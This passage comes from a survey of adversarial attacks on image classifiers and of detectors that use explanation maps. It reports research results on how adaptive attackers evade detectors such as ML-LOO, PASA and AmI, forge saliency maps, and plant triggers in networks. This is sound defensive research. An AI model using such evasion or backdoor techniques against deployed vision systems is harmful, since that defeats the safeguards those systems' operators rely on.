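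The laser fooled a second network, a ResNet-18, in both situations that Sánchez Collado tested on it. Filtering out the laser's colour restored the correct label for both networks. A gentler filter that only dimmed bright green spots protected the original network but not the ResNet-18. Converting the picture to grey made both networks miss a real failure even without a laser, because the picture's colour indicated the failure.

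Another experiment in the thesis does compare explanations with random choice, though on electrical signals and with an attacker who corrupts the training data. The attacker added noise to 160 of each signal's 640 values. Accuracy fell from 98% to 69% when the attacker chose the values at random, and to 39% when they used LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. With SHAP values, it fell only to 80%. The results varied widely between runs, but they provide no evidence that SHAP values help an attacker lower overall accuracy more than random choice does.

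## Tests of detectors on fixed attacks

Defenders can look for signs of an attack by computing the same importance scores that attackers use to choose which pixels to change. Several detectors of this kind caught more than 90% of attacked images in their designers' own tests. Results were much worse for some attacks missing from the training data and for some small perturbations. None of these detectors supplies the correct label for an image it flags.

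### The traces of sparse and dense perturbations

Sparse attacks such as JSMA change a few pixels a lot, while dense attacks such as FGSM and PGD change almost every pixel slightly. Suppose a flat grey area has 28 × 28 pixels, each with a brightness of 0.5. A sparse attack that turns 32 scattered pixels white creates 128 brightness jumps of 0.5, one between each white pixel and each of its four neighbours. A dense attack that moves every pixel up or down by 0.1 creates 756 jumps of 0.2 if the two pixels move in opposite directions in half of all neighbouring pairs.

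The squared jumps add up to almost the same total, 32 for the sparse attack and 30 for the dense one. But a detector that uses the largest jump would find only the sparse attack, because the edges of ordinary objects also produce jumps of 0.2. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) predicts that existing detectors would catch its attack about as easily as other sparse attacks, but adds that detection leaves the basic problem unsolved, since the network still cannot recognise the altered image.

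The two kinds of attack also affect importance maps differently. In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) compared maps before and after attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. When an attack changed only a few pixels, the map for the wrong class shifted towards or away from those pixels, while the map for the true class hardly changed. PGD instead spread the importance around the object. In the Grad-CAM maps, PGD disrupted the region for the true class and moved the region for the wrong class to roughly the same place.

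A detector that checks where the most important region lies might therefore catch a pixel attack but miss PGD. Kotyan and Vargas think such differences help explain why some defences work against one attack but not another. They judged the maps by eye on a handful of images, so they could not establish how often each pattern occurs. Their pixel attack was also black-box, while PGD was white-box, so sparsity may not be the only cause of the differences.

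*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) proves a lower bound on how many of the features altered by a successful sparse attack must rank among the most important. The proof covers classifiers that apply a model to many random groups of an image's features and take a vote. An attacker who changes a few features can alter only the votes of groups that contain at least one of them. The winning label changes only if enough of those groups vote for the new one, and those votes raise the importance scores of the altered features. A defender can use the scores to find where an attacker made changes, but not to determine whether an attack took place.

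### What a score on fixed attacks leaves open

Many studies summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots its true-positive rate against its false-positive rate. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks when the defender allows few false alarms.

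In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) show that a detector can score well on fixed attacks and still be easy to evade. They trained a detector on the feature maps in the classifier's first layer, and it flagged 99% of attacked images. When they then attacked the classifier and the detector together, nearly 100% of the attacks succeeded.

### ML-LOO: the spread of leave-one-out scores

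A pixel's leave-one-out score is how much the predicted class's probability falls when the defender sets that pixel to zero. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ML-LOO*, found that these scores vary more from pixel to pixel in attacked images than in clean ones. They measured the variation by the interquartile range, the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

Here are invented scores for two images of nine pixels, in ascending order:

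| | Leave-one-out scores | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0, 0, **0.01**, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, **0.02**, 0.03, 0.20 | 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 |
| Attacked image | −0.12, −0.08, **−0.05**, −0.01, 0.02, 0.04, **0.07**, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.07 − (−0.05) = 0.12 |

When nine scores are sorted, the third and seventh are the 25th and 75th percentiles. A detector with a threshold of 0.05 on the interquartile range flags the second image and passes the first, which is clean. The clean image has the highest single score, 0.20, but raising that score to 0.90 would leave the image's interquartile range at 0.01.

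A sparse attack therefore triggers this detector only if the scores of many pixels spread out. Extreme scores on the few altered pixels are not enough. Yang and colleagues suspect that attacks push images into an unstable region near the boundary between two classes, where small changes anywhere can affect the output. JSMA stops as soon as the label changes, so it probably leaves images in such a region.

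Measuring only the output layer is not enough when the attacker makes the network highly confident in the wrong label, so ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out) also measures how much blanking each pixel changes individual neurons in the middle layers. It calculates the spread of these changes for each neuron, then combines the spreads by logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability of attack. For each type of attack, the researchers trained the detector on 1,000 attacked images and their 1,000 originals, and tested it on another 1,000 of each.

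The table shows the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that ML-LOO caught on a ResNet, at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. In the last two columns, the detector had trained only on images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack. DeepFool and the Boundary Attack both search for changes with a small L2 norm.

| Attack | Same attack in training, 1% | Same attack in training, 5% | Carlini-Wagner in training, 1% | Carlini-Wagner in training, 5% |
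|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 86% | 98% | – | – |
| DeepFool | 89% | 96% | 72% | 96% |
| Boundary Attack | 92% | 99% | 82% | 97% |
| JSMA | 46% | 82% | 45% | 91% |
| PGD | 96% | 98% | 21% | 48% |
| FGSM | 82% | 99% | 4% | 14% |

When ML-LOO was trained and tested on the same attack, JSMA was the hardest for it to catch. Its AUC on JSMA was 0.98, but it caught fewer than half of the JSMA images at a false-positive rate of 1%, 82% at 5%, and 99% at 10%. LID, an older detector that measures the local geometry of the network's internal features, did better at the 5% rate, catching 98%.

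Yang and colleagues' detector, trained on Carlini-Wagner images, also detects JSMA, DeepFool and the Boundary Attack, but it missed 86% of FGSM images at a false-positive rate of 5%. Their conclusion that such a detector can detect unknown attacks therefore holds for only some attacks. This is probably because JSMA, DeepFool and the Boundary Attack, like Carlini-Wagner, usually end just past the boundary between classes, while FGSM and PGD use their whole perturbation budget and can end well beyond it.

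A separate test supports this explanation. The researchers trained ML-LOO on Carlini-Wagner images at mixed confidence levels. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 94% of new high-confidence images, 42% of a mixed set and only 21% of low-confidence images. Three rival detectors did worse in all three cases, but ML-LOO's detection rate still depended heavily on the attack's confidence level.

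Yang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. The interquartile range that ML-LOO measures is not differentiable, so the attacker lowered the standard deviation of the scores instead. The attack fooled both the classifier and ML-LOO on 36% of images, with changes more than three times as large as before. When ML-LOO also used the standard deviation, so that the attacker could target the same statistic, the figure rose to 52%. Part of the detector's resistance may therefore come from measuring a different statistic from the one the attacker minimised.

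ML-LOO is also slow because it runs the network once for each pixel value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. The reported false-positive rates may be too low, since the test used only clean images that the classifier labelled correctly. Clean images that the classifier mislabels often lie close to a decision boundary, and a detector that responds to instability could flag more of them. The study measures only detection and does not try to recover the correct labels of flagged images.

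### Detectors trained on SHAP values

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, compute SHAP values for the neurons in the classifier's second-to-last layer instead of for the pixels. Each neuron gets one value per class. A ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 has 64 neurons in this layer and ten classes, so each image has a "signature" of 640 numbers. A small neural network estimates the probability that the image is adversarial from this signature.

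The training data for CIFAR-10 consisted of about 19,500 normal images and 10,100 adversarial ones, which the researchers made with a range of white-box and black-box attacks. The AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. To test detection of unfamiliar attacks, they left one combination of attack and distance measure out of the training data at a time. The AUC was then almost the same on CIFAR-10, at 0.965, and slightly higher on MNIST, at 0.973.

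Testing on attacks omitted from training is better evidence of generalisation than testing on familiar ones, but the omitted attacks were not entirely new to the detector. If the researchers left out PGD with an L2 limit, for example, the training data could still include PGD with an L-infinity limit. Fidel and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, which they say would be difficult because computing SHAP values is not differentiable. However, ML-LOO's designers got around a similar obstacle by attacking a substitute statistic.

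The signatures may also contain information about the right label. In one example, an attack made the classifier label a car as a cat. Normal cars had five distinctive rows in their signatures. The attacked car kept two of them and gained part of the pattern typical of cats. Fidel and colleagues speculate that the two rows it kept correspond to features that a small perturbation cannot easily change. They did not test whether a classifier could use those rows to label the car correctly, and they report no labels for flagged images.

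Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, used the SHAP values of pixels to detect attacks on ImageNet photographs. They made 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images with I-FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method (BIM), and kept 20% for testing. Logistic regression detected the attacks with about 99% accuracy, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached at least 99.8%. Training and test images came from the same attack at the same strength, so this was an easy test. The attacks fooled the classifier in more than 98% of cases, and the detectors did not correct those labels.

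The SHAP values tended to be smaller for attacked images than for clean ones. This seems to conflict with ML-LOO, where the scores of attacked images spread more widely. The studies used different networks and importance scores, but the attacks may also explain the difference. In Saito and Wang's example, the network labelled an attacked image of an elephant "ping-pong ball" with 99.21% confidence, so the image was probably far from the decision boundary, where changing one pixel has little effect. If so, an attack can make the scores either unusually varied or unusually small.

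### Detectors that use saliency maps

After the failure of their first detector, Zhang and colleagues trained another on the image together with its saliency map, the raw gradient of the predicted class. They stacked the two like extra colour channels and gave them to a convolutional network, which classified the input as clean or attacked. The idea is that an attacked image and its saliency map do not fit together as they do for a clean image. Unlike most studies of detectors, theirs also reports how often the classifier gave attacked images the right label:

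| Images and attack | Classifier right on clean images | Classifier right on attacked images | Detector right on clean images | Detector right on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 3% | 99% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 81% | 13% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 81% | 6% | 94% | 95% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, iterated FGSM | 90% | 9% | 91% | 91% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 95% of Carlini-Wagner images, but the classifier labelled only 6% of them correctly.

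On CIFAR-10, the detectors trained on FGSM generalised poorly to JSMA, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to JSMA's large changes to a small group of pixels. Detectors trained on iterated versions of FGSM did better on both attacks, so a detector trained on dense perturbations can still recognise sparse ones.

Accuracy also depended on the size of the perturbations used in training. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the largest FGSM perturbations was right only 58% of the time on the smallest, while one trained on the smallest was right 91% of the time on the largest. A defender should therefore include small perturbations in the training data, even though they are harder to learn from.

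Zhang and colleagues say existing adaptive attacks cannot directly defeat the new detector, because the attacker must keep the image and its saliency map consistent. They report no test of this claim. Their JSMA tests exclude ImageNet because the attack's search for pixels was too slow there.

*Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that needs no training. The detector lays a faint Grad-CAM map over the image, classifies the result and flags the image if the label changes. The map should strengthen the evidence for the right class in a clean image, while an attacked image may have a less stable label. The researchers found the map alone was not enough, so they also shifted the brightness of each colour channel.

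The results for VGG-16 on ImageNet allow a comparison of the two changes:

| Change before the second classification | Clean images flagged | FGSM images flagged | Carlini-Wagner images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM map at 10% strength | 5.2% | 18.4% | 30.4% |
| Brightness shift | 6.3% | 82.8% | 63.8% |
| Both | 6.3% | 82.8% | 69.6% |

Most of the detection comes from the brightness shift. Adding the importance map did not improve detection of FGSM, and improved detection of Carlini-Wagner by about six percentage points. Using a stronger map alone detected more attacks, but at 50% strength it also changed the labels of 30.5% of clean images. Ye and colleagues did not publish their CIFAR-10 results, saying that the small images gave poor maps and made detection difficult. Their system does not label the images it flags. They did not test it against JSMA or an adaptive attack.

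### PASA: sensitivity to added noise

In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) detect attacks by adding random noise to an image and measuring how much its logits and integrated-gradients scores change. They set a threshold for each change using 5,000 clean images and no attacked ones, but they chose the amount of noise that worked best on a validation set of clean and attacked images.

Noise changed the logits of attacked images more than those of clean images on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that attacked photographs often lie far from the network's training images, in a region where further noise has little effect.

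The paper gives two conflicting decision rules. One flags an image if either measurement fails its threshold, and the other only if both fail. If each threshold wrongly flags 5% of clean images and the errors are independent, the first rule would flag 9.75% of clean images and the second 0.25%. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results has to know which rule the researchers used.

These are PASA's detection rates with thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 5%:

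| Attack and largest change per pixel | MNIST | CIFAR-10, ResNet | ImageNet, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 97.0% | 22.9% | 15.1% |
| BIM, 8/255 | 8.2% | 10.9% | 16.3% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 100% | 25.2% | 99.1% |
| PGD, 32/255 | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 0.15 | 3.4% | 97.8% | 87.3% |

PASA caught almost all the strong PGD attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it caught only a quarter of those with the smaller perturbation limit. On ImageNet, it caught 99% of PGD images and 16% of BIM images with the same limit, although the two attacks are closely related. In this experiment, PGD started from a random point and took 40 steps, whereas BIM took ten, and such details can evidently determine whether the detector works.

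Bhusal and colleagues say PASA is suited to L-infinity attacks and may miss changes that are small or confined to a few pixels. Its AUC was only 0.59 against an L2 version of PGD on CIFAR-10, though four other detectors did worse. Their main experiments do not include JSMA.

They also tested a simplified form of ML-LOO, which uses integrated gradients and only the output layer, and learns its threshold from clean images. Its average AUC was 0.90 on MNIST but only 0.51 and 0.61 on two CIFAR-10 networks. The full method also uses the middle layers and trains on attacked images, so these results do not directly contradict those of Yang and colleagues, but they suggest that the spread of scores at the output is not a reliable sign of attack by itself.

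For an adaptive test on CIFAR-10, the researchers altered PGD so that each attacked image kept logits and importance scores close to those of its original. PASA's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.69, and the attack still fooled the classifier every time. The attack took about 28 seconds per image, compared with 0.065 seconds for ordinary PGD. An AUC of 0.69 is closer to chance (0.5) than to the original score, though the researchers call PASA's performance under this attack competitive. PASA measures an image's sensitivity to noise, but the attack matched the images before noise was added. An attack that matched this sensitivity directly might lower the AUC further.

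### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Some newer detectors find attacks without using importance scores. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes one that calculates 51 statistics from the image alone, including measures of its frequencies, brightness gradients, edges and textures. Simple classifiers trained on these statistics detected attacks with high accuracy, including attacks absent from the training data. Importance scores served only to explain the detector's decisions, and showed that frequency and gradient statistics contributed most.

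Fidel and colleagues list an earlier detector that ran statistical tests on the raw inputs and caught 99% of FGSM images on MNIST, but only 80% of images from JSMA, a sparse attack. A detector that examines only the image gives no information about which features the classifier used, so it offers little help in correcting the label.

Multi-task consistency instead compares the outputs of two networks that perform different tasks on the same image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, apply it to street scenes from a car's camera. One network draws a labelled box around each object, and the other traces each object's outline. Two detections match if they have the same label and overlap by at least a set amount, such as 50%. The consistency score is

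C = 2m / (n₁ + n₂)

where m is the number of matches and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of objects that the two networks find. If they find eight and ten objects and six match, C is 12/18, or 0.67. If an attack makes the first network report 40 objects while the second reports 12, with only two matches, C falls to 4/52, or 0.08. The detector flags an image when C is below a threshold, and it requires no attacked images for training.

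Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 images with a 40-step PGD attack that could change each value by at most 16/255. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. The attack was harder to detect at smaller limits. They also tested a local attack, a printed stop sign with an adversarial pattern, but not JSMA. The pattern hid the sign from the object detector at distances of 20 and 25 metres, but the outlining network still found it, and the disagreement raised an alarm.

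In the pairs that were best at detecting attacks, the attack fooled both networks in different ways. An attack on one object detector cut its mean average precision, which measures the accuracy of locations and labels from 0 to 100, from 30.2 to 0.18. It also cut the score of an outlining network with a similar design from 19.8 to 1.5. The networks' errors differed enough for the system to flag the image, but neither output was usable. An outlining network with a different design fell less, from 21.0 to 9.4, but such pairs were generally worse at detecting attacks. Choosing the pair that detects attacks best can therefore mean giving up the chance of a usable output from the second network.

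The adaptive test used another pair of networks, and the results also show why disagreement does not reveal the correct output:

| | Object detector's precision | Outlining network's precision | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Attack on the object detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Attack on the outlining network | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Attack on both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
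| Attack on both that also rewards agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

When the attacker targeted only the outlining network, the object detector kept more than half of its precision. A low consistency score would not indicate which of the two networks to trust.

The attacker in the last row tried to make both networks wrong in the same way. This raised the networks' agreement, but not to the level seen on clean images. The detector still had an AUC of 0.95 when the attacker gave agreement the most weight. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better formula for rewarding agreement could make the attack stronger.

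## Tests by attackers who know the detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors and bypassed all of them. None of the ten used importance maps, but later experiments show that an attacker can fake those too.

### Two conditions at once

An adaptive attacker needs an image that meets two conditions. The classifier must give it a wrong label, and the detector's suspicion score must stay below the threshold. Carlini and Wagner turn each condition into a penalty and look for the image that minimises

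(L2 size of the change)² + c · (label penalty + detector penalty)

where c sets how much the penalties count against the size. If some mislabelled images near the original escape the detector, the attacker can still succeed, but may need a larger change.

The three-pixel image (1, 0.5, 0) from the first section shows how an attacker who knows the detector can evade it. The image's label flips once the score S falls from 3 to 2.6. The smallest L2 change that achieves this darkens pixel 2 by 0.06 and brightens pixel 3 by 0.09, for a total size of 0.111. Suppose pixel 3 is black in all clean images, so a detector flags any image where it is brighter than 0.05. The detector catches this attack, but an attacker who knows the rule can brighten pixel 3 by only 0.05 and darken pixel 2 by 0.125. S still falls to 2.6 and the detector does not flag the image, though the change is now 21% larger, at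 0.135.

### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner define three attackers. The first does not know that the detector exists, so it uses a fixed attack. The second knows the detector and all its parameters. The third knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data, so it has to build a copy of the detector and transfer attacks from the copy to the original.

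Carlini and Wagner used their own L2 attack, always aimed at a particular wrong label. Several of the detectors they tested use principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies most. Another uses dropout, which switches off random neurons, and flags an image if the network's output varies too much from run to run.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows it |
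|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST: 98.5% flagged. CIFAR-10: 70%, with 40% false positives | Always succeeds; change 10% larger on MNIST |
| Second network that examines the image | MNIST: 98% flagged. CIFAR-10: 70%, with 40% false positives | Always succeeds; change 13% larger on MNIST |
| Second network that examines an inner layer | CIFAR-10: 81% flagged, with 28% false positives | Succeeds; change 34% larger |
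| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST |
| Classifier restricted to the main components | Not tested | Succeeds with smaller changes than an ordinary convolutional network needs (MNIST) |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage flags 62% on MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10, with 37% and 40% false positives | Not needed |
| Statistical test on a whole set of images | Fails on both | Not needed |
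| How typical the inner features are | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST; change 86% larger |
| Variation under dropout | 75% flagged on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% succeed; change 80% larger on MNIST, about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring before classification | Stops 80% of low-confidence attacks | Succeeds; change no larger |

Many of the detectors failed even against the attacker who did not know about them. Their designers had mostly tested them on weaker attacks. The network that examines an inner layer flagged 99% of images from FGSM or JSMA, but only 81% from the Carlini-Wagner attack, with many false alarms. On MNIST, the dropout detector's detection rate fell from 96% to 75%.

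MNIST was also an unusually easy test. The detector based on the image's principal components worked there because the border of a clean digit is almost always black, and ordinary attacks brighten it slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs don't have a black border, and the detector found no difference between clean and attacked images. The detector that measures how typical the features are did even worse on CIFAR-10, where 80% of attacked images looked more typical than their originals.

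Keeping the parameters secret added little protection. For the detector with an extra class, Carlini and Wagner trained the attacker's copy on one half of the data and the defender's on the other. The attack transferred to the defender's copy 98% of the time, and its changes to the images were 4% larger than those the same transfer attack needed without a detector.

Dropout was the most effective defence because the attacker has to fool many random versions of the network, which is about as hard as transferring an attack to an unknown network. Even so, the changes to CIFAR-10 images remained invisible, and those to MNIST images were almost noticeable.

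The dropout experiment also shows that a weak adaptive attack can easily make a detector look more robust than it is. In Carlini and Wagner's first attempt, the detector still caught 60% of the images. They found that their detector penalty guided the search poorly, replaced it with one that averages over several random versions of the network, and reached a 98% success rate. ML-LOO and PASA partly withstood adaptive attacks by their own designers, but they too could be less robust than those tests suggest.

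### Why a map can change while the label stays the same

Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that an attacker can produce arbitrary importance maps with a negligible effect on the prediction, even though a map seems harder to fake than a single suspicion score. It seems harder because a map has a value for every pixel and depends on how the network reached its decision.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely perceptible changes to images that turned the feature-importance map into a picture of their choice but hardly altered the network's output. One map read "this explanation was manipulated". They trace the problem to the geometry of the network's output, which can barely change while its slope changes rapidly.

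A score with two pixels is enough to show this:

S = 2 + 0.5x₂ + 0.01 · sin(100x₁)

If pixel 1 is black, the derivatives are 1 for pixel 1 and 0.5 for pixel 2, so a gradient map ranks pixel 1 first. Brightening pixel 1 by 0.0157, about four of the 255 brightness levels, reduces its derivative to zero. Pixel 2 then ranks first, although S has risen by only 0.01. The sine term changes S too little to affect the label, but its slope is steep enough to change the ranking.

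The curvature of the ripples limits how much the map can change. Here, the derivative for pixel 1 changes by at most 100 per unit of brightness, so a step of 0.0157 can change it by at most 1.57. Dombrowski and colleagues derive a limit on how much an attacker can manipulate a real network's map, and use it to propose ways of making maps more stable.

Integrated gradients and SHAP values can also be manipulated, even though they combine information from more than one point, which might be expected to smooth out such ripples. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) changed both kinds of map, as well as ordinary saliency maps, on ImageNet photographs using only the network's predictions and explanations. In a single step, the attack faintly mixes in parts of a picture from the second most likely class. It changed the maps more than random noise of the same nominal strength did, especially on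 a vision transformer, but it also altered the images slightly more.

These attacks keep the correct label, so they do not evade a detector, but they could make a detector that uses importance maps flag a correctly labelled image. To evade such a detector, an attacker needs an image that the model mislabels but whose importance map looks normal.

### Wrong labels with normal-looking maps

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) introduced attacks that make a network output a chosen wrong label while either preserving or replacing its feature-importance map. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) measured how well attacks of this kind work on Grad-CAM. They tested three small ResNets on CIFAR-10, limited the change to each pixel value to 8/255, and counted any wrong label as a success.

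An attack on the label alone changed the map by an average of 0.061, measured as the mean squared difference between maps with values from 0 to 1. When the attacker also tried to preserve the map, the average change was at most 0.001, and the networks still mislabelled every image. In another version, the attacker tried to make the map look like a square. The networks again mislabelled every image, and 99.8% of the maps matched the square closely enough to pass a threshold based on seven people's judgements.

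Controlling the map therefore did not lower the attacker's success rate under this limit, but it took more computation. The label attack was close to full strength after a few steps, while controlling the map took at least 200.

The attack's success again depended on its objective. When Hahnemann and colleagues pushed images away from their true class while trying to preserve the map, 63% of the labels stayed correct. Targeting the most probable wrong class reduced this to zero.

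The experiment did not include a detector, so it gives no evasion rate for any of the systems in the previous section. Grad-CAM is also known to be particularly vulnerable to manipulation. Detectors that use SHAP values or noise sensitivity might be harder to fool, but their results on fixed attacks don't establish this.

An attacker who can tamper with the network itself can also plant hidden triggers in it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) describes triggers that make a network output both a chosen label and a chosen feature-importance map. The network behaves normally on images without a trigger, and the false map can hide traces of the attack on the label.

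### AmI, a detector based on facial features

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) introduced AmI, an explanation-based detector that an outsider later re-tested. They designed it for VGG-Face, a network that identifies people in photographs. They reasoned that the network should recognise a face by features people can see, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, whereas an attack works through neurons that don't correspond to such features.

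To find the neurons that respond to the nose, "Attacks Meet Interpretability" pasted other people's noses into a photograph and noted which neurons changed most. It then pasted the original nose into photographs of other people and noted which neurons changed least. The neurons on both lists are the "witnesses" for the nose. Ten photographs were enough, and each layer had fewer than 20 witnesses per feature, out of 64 to 4,096 neurons.

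AmI then runs a second version of the network that amplifies the witnesses and weakens other strongly active neurons. If the two versions identify different people, AmI flags the image. It flagged 94% of attacked images on average across seven kinds of attack, with a false-positive rate of 9.9%.

Tao and colleagues also left out the witnesses for one feature at a time. Detection hardly changed, which they took as a sign of robustness, but AmI's false-positive rate on clean photographs rose sharply, to between 18% and 27%.

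Carlini (2019) showed in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that AmI is not robust. The attack picked a random wrong person and, ignoring AmI, made an image that the original network identified as that person with high confidence. It then checked whether AmI's second network agreed and, if not, started again with another wrong person. This eventually worked for every photograph, after a median of 25 attempts, with no pixel value changed by more than 0.01.

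Carlini reports this as a detection rate of 0%, which measures something different from the original 94%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI would still reject about 97% of single attempts. But an attacker with a copy of AmI can test images in private and submit only the one that works. Carlini expected an attack aimed directly at AmI to be much more efficient.

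Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) partly defend AmI in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, objecting that Carlini counted only images that AmI had missed. The objection would be fair if the goal were to estimate the average detection rate, but a security test is meant to establish whether an attacker can find such an image, and Carlini found one every time.

Their main finding concerns a setting called β, which controls how strongly AmI amplifies the witnesses. In the code, the multiplier is

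2.15 − e^(−x/β)

where x depends on how active the neuron is. For x = 6, the published setting of β = 60 gives a multiplier of 1.25, while β = 5 gives 1.85. Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the published detection rates with β = 60:

| Attack | Published rate | Rate with β = 60 | β that reproduces the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
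| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender can't choose a different β for each attack without knowing which attack is coming.

Ma and colleagues then used Carlini's code to make 6,705 attacked images. AmI detected none of them with β = 60 and all of them with β = 5. However, those images were selected to get past β = 60, and the researchers did not repeat the attack against β = 5. They also give no false-positive rate for β = 5, where the stronger amplification probably makes the two networks disagree more often on clean photographs too. The 100% detection rate is therefore not good evidence that AmI withstands the attack.

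In three of the examples they list for β = 5, a correct flag would not help to identify the person, because the true identity, the original network's answer and the second network's answer are three different people.

### Making maps more stable by training

If attackers can manipulate importance maps, a defender can try to train the network so that its maps are harder to change. Hahnemann and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. PGD-AT, TRADES and MART are ordinary forms of adversarial training and ignore the maps. The researchers extended each method by attacking the map during training as well and penalising changes to it. In the simplest extension, the network minimises

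label loss on the attacked image + λ · (difference between the attacked image's map and the original network's map of the clean image)

where λ sets the weight of the map. They also tested ATEX and CRC, two older methods that stabilise maps using perturbations that are not worst-case attacks.

The attacker had full access to each trained network, and the researchers tuned the attack separately for each one. The table shows the results when the attacker wanted a wrong label and a square-shaped map:

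| Training method | Correct labels, clean images | Correct labels, attacked images | Maps forced into a square |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| MART | 74.6% | 38.0% | 0.1% |
| PGD-AT with maps | 77.8% | 26.0% | 0.5% |
| TRADES with maps | 81.4% | 29.2% | 0.0% |
| MART with maps | 80.4% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 3.7% | 22.2% |
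| CRC | 77.2% | 1.3% | 31.1% |

Ordinary adversarial training almost eliminated the square maps without using maps in training. Training with maps took about six times as long and made the labels less accurate under attack, although accuracy on clean images was somewhat higher. An attacker who wanted a square map with the correct label forged 99.9% of maps against the version of PGD-AT trained with maps, compared with 0.3% against ordinary PGD-AT. Hahnemann and colleagues do not know why ordinary training works so well.

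A network with a well-protected map can still give the wrong label. MART had the most accurate labels under attack, but 62% were wrong, including some that would have been wrong without an attack. The attacker changed the label of about half the images that MART labelled correctly when clean.

Explanation maps that stay the same under attack, which Hahnemann and colleagues want, may also be less useful to a detector that needs maps to look different when the label is wrong. When the attacker tried to preserve the map, ATEX labelled only 2.6% of images correctly, and the maps changed by an average of 0.008. Ordinary PGD-AT made the map harder to preserve, with an average change of 0.017 compared with at most 0.001 for the untrained defence. The larger change could help a detector, but this study did not test one.

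### Certified maps

Training offers no guarantee against a better attack. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide one for individual pixels in a map:

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add random noise to each.
2. Compute a map for each copy and mark a fixed share of the pixels, such as the top 30%, as important.
3. Certify a pixel as important or unimportant if a statistical test shows that it would get that mark in more than 75% of noisy copies. Leave the other pixels undecided.

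No perturbation with an L2 size below R can then change the status of a certified pixel, with 99.9% confidence. The radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 · 0.674 = 0.10

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹(0.75) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 75% of the time.

This radius is very small for a photograph. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker would reach it by changing about 650 of the 150,528 channel values by one brightness level. Changing every value by 8/255, a common limit for PGD, gives an L2 size of about 12, or 120 times the radius. More noise gives a larger radius but usually leaves fewer pixels certified.

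Anani and colleagues tested 12 importance methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images that two of the networks classified with high confidence. On ResNet-18, importance maps computed at the input pixels with raw gradients or integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels. The most stable methods were RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, and LRP, which traces the output score back through the layers. Maps from the final layer were generally more stable because they are coarser.

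A map can be stable without being informative. Maps of raw gradients from ResNet-18's final layer had many certified pixels, but they showed almost the same grid pattern for every image and located objects no better than chance.

The guarantee also does not help a detector recognise small attacks. It covers the thresholded map, not the label, so within the radius the certified pixels keep the same status even if the label changes. A detector that used only those pixels could not distinguish the attacked image from the clean one.

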